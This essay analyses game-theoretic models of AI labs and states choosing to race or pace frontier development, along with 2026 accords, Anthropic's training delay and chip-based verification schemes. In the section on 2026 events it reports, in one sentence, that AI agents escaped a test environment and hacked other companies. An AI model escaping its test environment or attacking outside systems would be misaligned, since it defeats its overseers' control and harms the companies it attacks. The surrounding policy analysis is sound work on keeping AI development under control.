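Most holders might prefer a slower race, but each has reason to fear slowing down alone. Deliberately developing AI capabilities more slowly than possible, so that safety work can keep up, is usually called pacing. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for it in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without a government making them.

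### Two firms and a moving safety line

In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A safety line, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay on or behind the line. Once the more advanced firm crosses it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk continues during a pause until the safety line catches up.

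A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns

e^(αA − βB)

Each competitor's progress raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together. Both discount future profit at rate r.

Suppose the two firms start level on the safety line. If they pace, they move at speed g and run no risk. Their profits grow at rate g(α − β), and the value of all future profit, in units of today's yearly profit, is

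P = 1/[r − g(α − β)]

If they race, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but a constant hazard λ (lambda) could end them at any time. Racing is worth

R = 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth that both firms give up by slowing down. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, they give up 2 percentage points of growth a year, so pacing is better if the yearly hazard is at least 0.02. If the hazard rises with distance from the line, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

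A firm that races forever is guaranteed at least R, whatever its rival does, so pacing cannot last when R is larger than P. When P is larger, each firm can deter the other from racing by being ready to race as soon as the other does.

There is also a higher cutoff. A firm with a lead can make both firms safer by slowing down, even if its rival never does, because the leader alone determines how far the frontier is beyond the line. Slowing from 1 to g lowers the leader's growth by (1 − g)α, since its rival doesn't slow down with it. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the reduction is 0.05 a year.

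| Effective hazard per year | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.05 | Pacing, but not a rule of always racing |

In the middle row, as in a stag hunt, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.01 and 0.025. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about what a disaster would do to everyone else, pacing would be easier still. But even above the higher cutoff, a leader already far beyond the safety line may prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

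### Secret progress

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Real laboratories use their newest systems internally before anyone outside knows about them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a system and deploying it. A system does not earn money, create danger or become visible until it is deployed. A firm that cheats can race in secret for time L and build a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps even if its rival then races at full speed.

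The table shows how long the lag can be before pacing breaks down, using their formula with a constant hazard, the earlier values and r = 0.10.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | None |
| 0.021 | 5 months |
| 0.03 | 4.8 years |
| 0.04 | 12.5 years |
| 0.05 or more | Any |

These growth rates would suit an ordinary industry. If profits, discounting and danger all ran ten times as fast, as they might during rapid self-improvement, 4.8 years would become about 25 weeks. Holders would then need to find out much sooner what is happening in one another's laboratories. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators in the firms, such as staff of the research group METR, to report on undeployed systems. Without such openness, both firms may race even when the hazard is very high, because racing remains an equilibrium if there is any lag in observing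 each other.

### From two firms to a hundred

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms. If we extend their model to any number of firms, both cutoffs stay the same, provided that a firm's profit depends on the average capability of its rivals and the danger depends only on the most advanced system.

The result changes if every firm that crosses the line adds its own hazard h. A hundred racing firms then face a total hazard of 100h, and pacing is better for them when that total is at least 0.02, which means h is at least 0.0002. With two firms, h has to be at least 0.01. If the other firms race, racing is still each firm's best reply for any h up to 0.05. In Conitzer's game, where players choose only once, adding players widened the range of risks that produced a prisoner's dilemma. Here the wider range leaves more room for cooperation, because the firms can watch one another and threaten to respond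 with a hundred-firm race, which would be very bad for all of them.

Such a threat is also easy to trigger by accident. Suppose everyone races as soon as anyone seems to have cheated, and each firm has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of looking guilty when it isn't. The first false alarm would come after a century on average with two firms, but after about two and a half years with a hundred. A large group would therefore need a milder punishment that falls only on the cheater, such as cutting off its supply of chips. Sabotage could also work, but it carries the risks of error described earlier.

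At first, a latecomer can race without endangering anyone, because it is still behind the safety line. If it races at full speed and starts a year's work at that speed behind a leader pacing at g = 0.5, it catches up in two years. The danger begins if it doesn't slow down when it reaches the line, and any new arrival might not. A follower that can download the leader's weights may arrive long before anyone has agreed terms with it.

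### Is a moratorium in a state's own interest?

States might hold back even without a threat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The 15 per cent figure is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers.

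Three other quantities matter. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W measures the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C. The last quantity, σ (sigma), is technological uncertainty: the larger it is, the less a state gains by racing, because luck matters more. For two equally capable states, their formulas give two thresholds. A state should pause if its rival also pauses when

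C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ))/2 − 1

and it should pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1)/2 − 1

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7), little uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

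In the first row, the two states face a stag hunt if catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. If it is ten times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does. Inequality between the states can cause a different problem. If one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause, then for C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the stronger state pauses while the weaker one races, hoping to overtake it.

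The model makes a moratorium look easier than it would be, because when two states pause, one of them still wins by building superintelligence safely. If a moratorium stopped development, nobody would win, and a state that broke it could be certain of coming first. In the winner-takes-all case, breaking the moratorium would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C. If a world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each state, the moratorium holds only when C is above 2.3, instead of 1.6. If such a world is worth no more than losing, C must be above 5.7.

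Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder with more players, and extending their formulas to n equal states supports this. The factor of one half becomes (n − 1)/n, because each state starts with a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by gambling. With a hundred states, the thresholds in the first row rise from 1.6 to 4.1 and from 8.9 to 18.5. Most of the increase occurs by ten states.

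They also argue that fear of losing control is growing, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But C measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning. Leaders who become more afraid of superintelligence may also become more eager to have it, which would leave C unchanged.

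### What companies and governments did in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. If the signers are right that these tools do not yet exist, the holders could not enforce a common speed even if they agreed on one.

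President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, xAI, Meta and Anthropic then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models themselves, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It sets no speed limit, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. No Chinese developer signed it, and neither did Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model.

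Anthropic went further on its own. In November, it put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to guard its weights better and improve alignment (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that this is a substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones in December. But delaying the training of one model does not delay all other research by as much. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

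Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) assumes that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, about half the length of Burtsev's fastest step from AGI to superintelligence (164 days). Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI* (2026). Six of those would add 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

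In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, Anthropic is acting like a leader that slows down while its rivals catch up, which is a good strategy only if the rivals also slow down once they have caught up. Amodei's proposals for legislation would make that more likely. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles, including a speed limit and evaluators with the same access as employees. Such a law could let rivals know within days that a company had begun to race, but it would apply only to companies under American jurisdiction.

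The two governments with most of the world's chips have agreed on very little about AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for AI to stay under human control. The American Treasury Secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks includes this commitment. Even if both sides keep to it, it would not limit how fast they make their systems smarter.

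| Step | Does it limit speed? | Can rivals check it? | Does it bind everyone who matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | No, it asks for tools to do so | There is nothing to check | No, it makes a request |
| White House accord | No | Partly, if auditors publish what they find | No, it is voluntary and American |
| Anthropic's training delay | Yes, briefly | Not without access to its data centres | No, only Anthropic |
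| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slightly | Only with evaluators inside the company | No, only Anthropic |
| US–China talks | No | No, the leaders published no terms | It involves the two leading states, but binds neither |

### Checking without watching everyone

Inspectors can enforce a limit more easily if it applies to something they can count or measure. Tests of an AI's abilities are too imprecise for this, as Rendall and colleagues note, but inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. Since the United States and China have most of the world's chips, an agreement between them could cover most of the machines that could train a frontier system.

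The number of chips a holder has shows how fast it could go, but not what it is using them for. The same data centre can train a new model in the morning and answer medical questions in the afternoon. Inspectors would have to look at some of this work, which might include very private matters, but sampling would keep the intrusion small. If a holder uses 1 per cent of its chips for forbidden training, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those chips, whether the holder owns ten thousand or a million. Inspectors would see even less private information if each chip stored only a fingerprint of the model it was training, a short code that changes whenever the model does. They could later compare this with the holder's own account of the training.

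Sampling cannot find chips in an undeclared data centre. Frontier data centres are hard to hide, but a copy of a finished system may need very little hardware. The record of smaller models suggests that home computers could run an AGI a year or so after the first one appeared. If so, an authority that wanted to know about every copy would have to look inside people's homes, which would require the kind of state that Buterin fears. Monitoring only large training runs could still slow the frontier, with little loss of privacy.

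Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) suggests that if legal liability proves too weak a restraint, industrial-scale AI chips could be built to run only with new signatures each week from three international bodies. This would require no information about what people compute. Because the same signatures would work for every chip, the bodies could not shut down one holder's chips and leave another's running. In an emergency, they could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The method would also bind latecomers if every manufacturer took part. However, chips already in use would still run without signatures, and any one of the three bodies could stop everybody's work by refusing to sign.

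### Fewer holders or more?

All of this is easier with fewer holders. Developers could limit the number by guarding their model weights and selling access instead of copies, and governments could restrict chip sales. Herd's argument supports such limits, since each additional holder is another possible attacker.

Companies could also merge. In Gan's baseline, merging three laboratories into two would still leave a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 6 per cent if all three stayed separately owned but followed a common speed rule. The case for merging everyone into a single project is therefore strongest if nobody can enforce a common rule on separate projects.

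Whoever controlled a single project might use it to rule everyone else. Suppose the project moved at the pace of Gan's common rule and permanent tyranny were as bad as a catastrophe. With his baseline numbers, the project would be better than racing if it added less than about a 73 per cent chance of tyranny. If the risk from racing at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, that limit falls to about 22 per cent. It can therefore be reasonable to prefer a moderately dangerous race to a world government with the only superintelligence, though people who expect the race to end in disaster may accept almost any government.

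People also worry about concentrated power when AI companies propose the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that regulation would mainly protect the profits of established firms.

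The details of a speed limit can show whether it would protect the leader's advantage. In one model, a leader that slows down gives up its lead, because the follower may race until it catches up. A freeze that held every company at its current level would preserve the leader's advantage while it lasted. A limit tied to a safety standard would let smaller companies and other countries catch up, but it would also put more holders at the frontier.

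Having many holders also has advantages. If no system can defeat all the others, a mistake in one of them need not decide everyone's future, and people can learn from it before they build the next. Weaker holders can also combine against one that grows too strong, though Jackson and Nei's results suggest that such alliances may not last. Some safety measures make a world with many holders more likely, even if nobody intends it, because defences that stop a rogue AI from disabling its rivals would also stop a well-meaning holder from disabling a reckless one.

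Buterin would build up defences first, an approach he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. It means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over others, such as secure software, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines. Stronger defences would reduce the reward for striking first and make it less important to know who all the holders are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, better preparation also moves the safety line forward faster, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

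The approach depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe's arithmetic gives some reason to expect this in software, but less in missile defence. Biology may favour attackers. A government that relied on defence for its computer networks might still want to restrict the few AI capabilities that help people design pathogens. That restriction would be much narrower than a limit on who may have an AGI.
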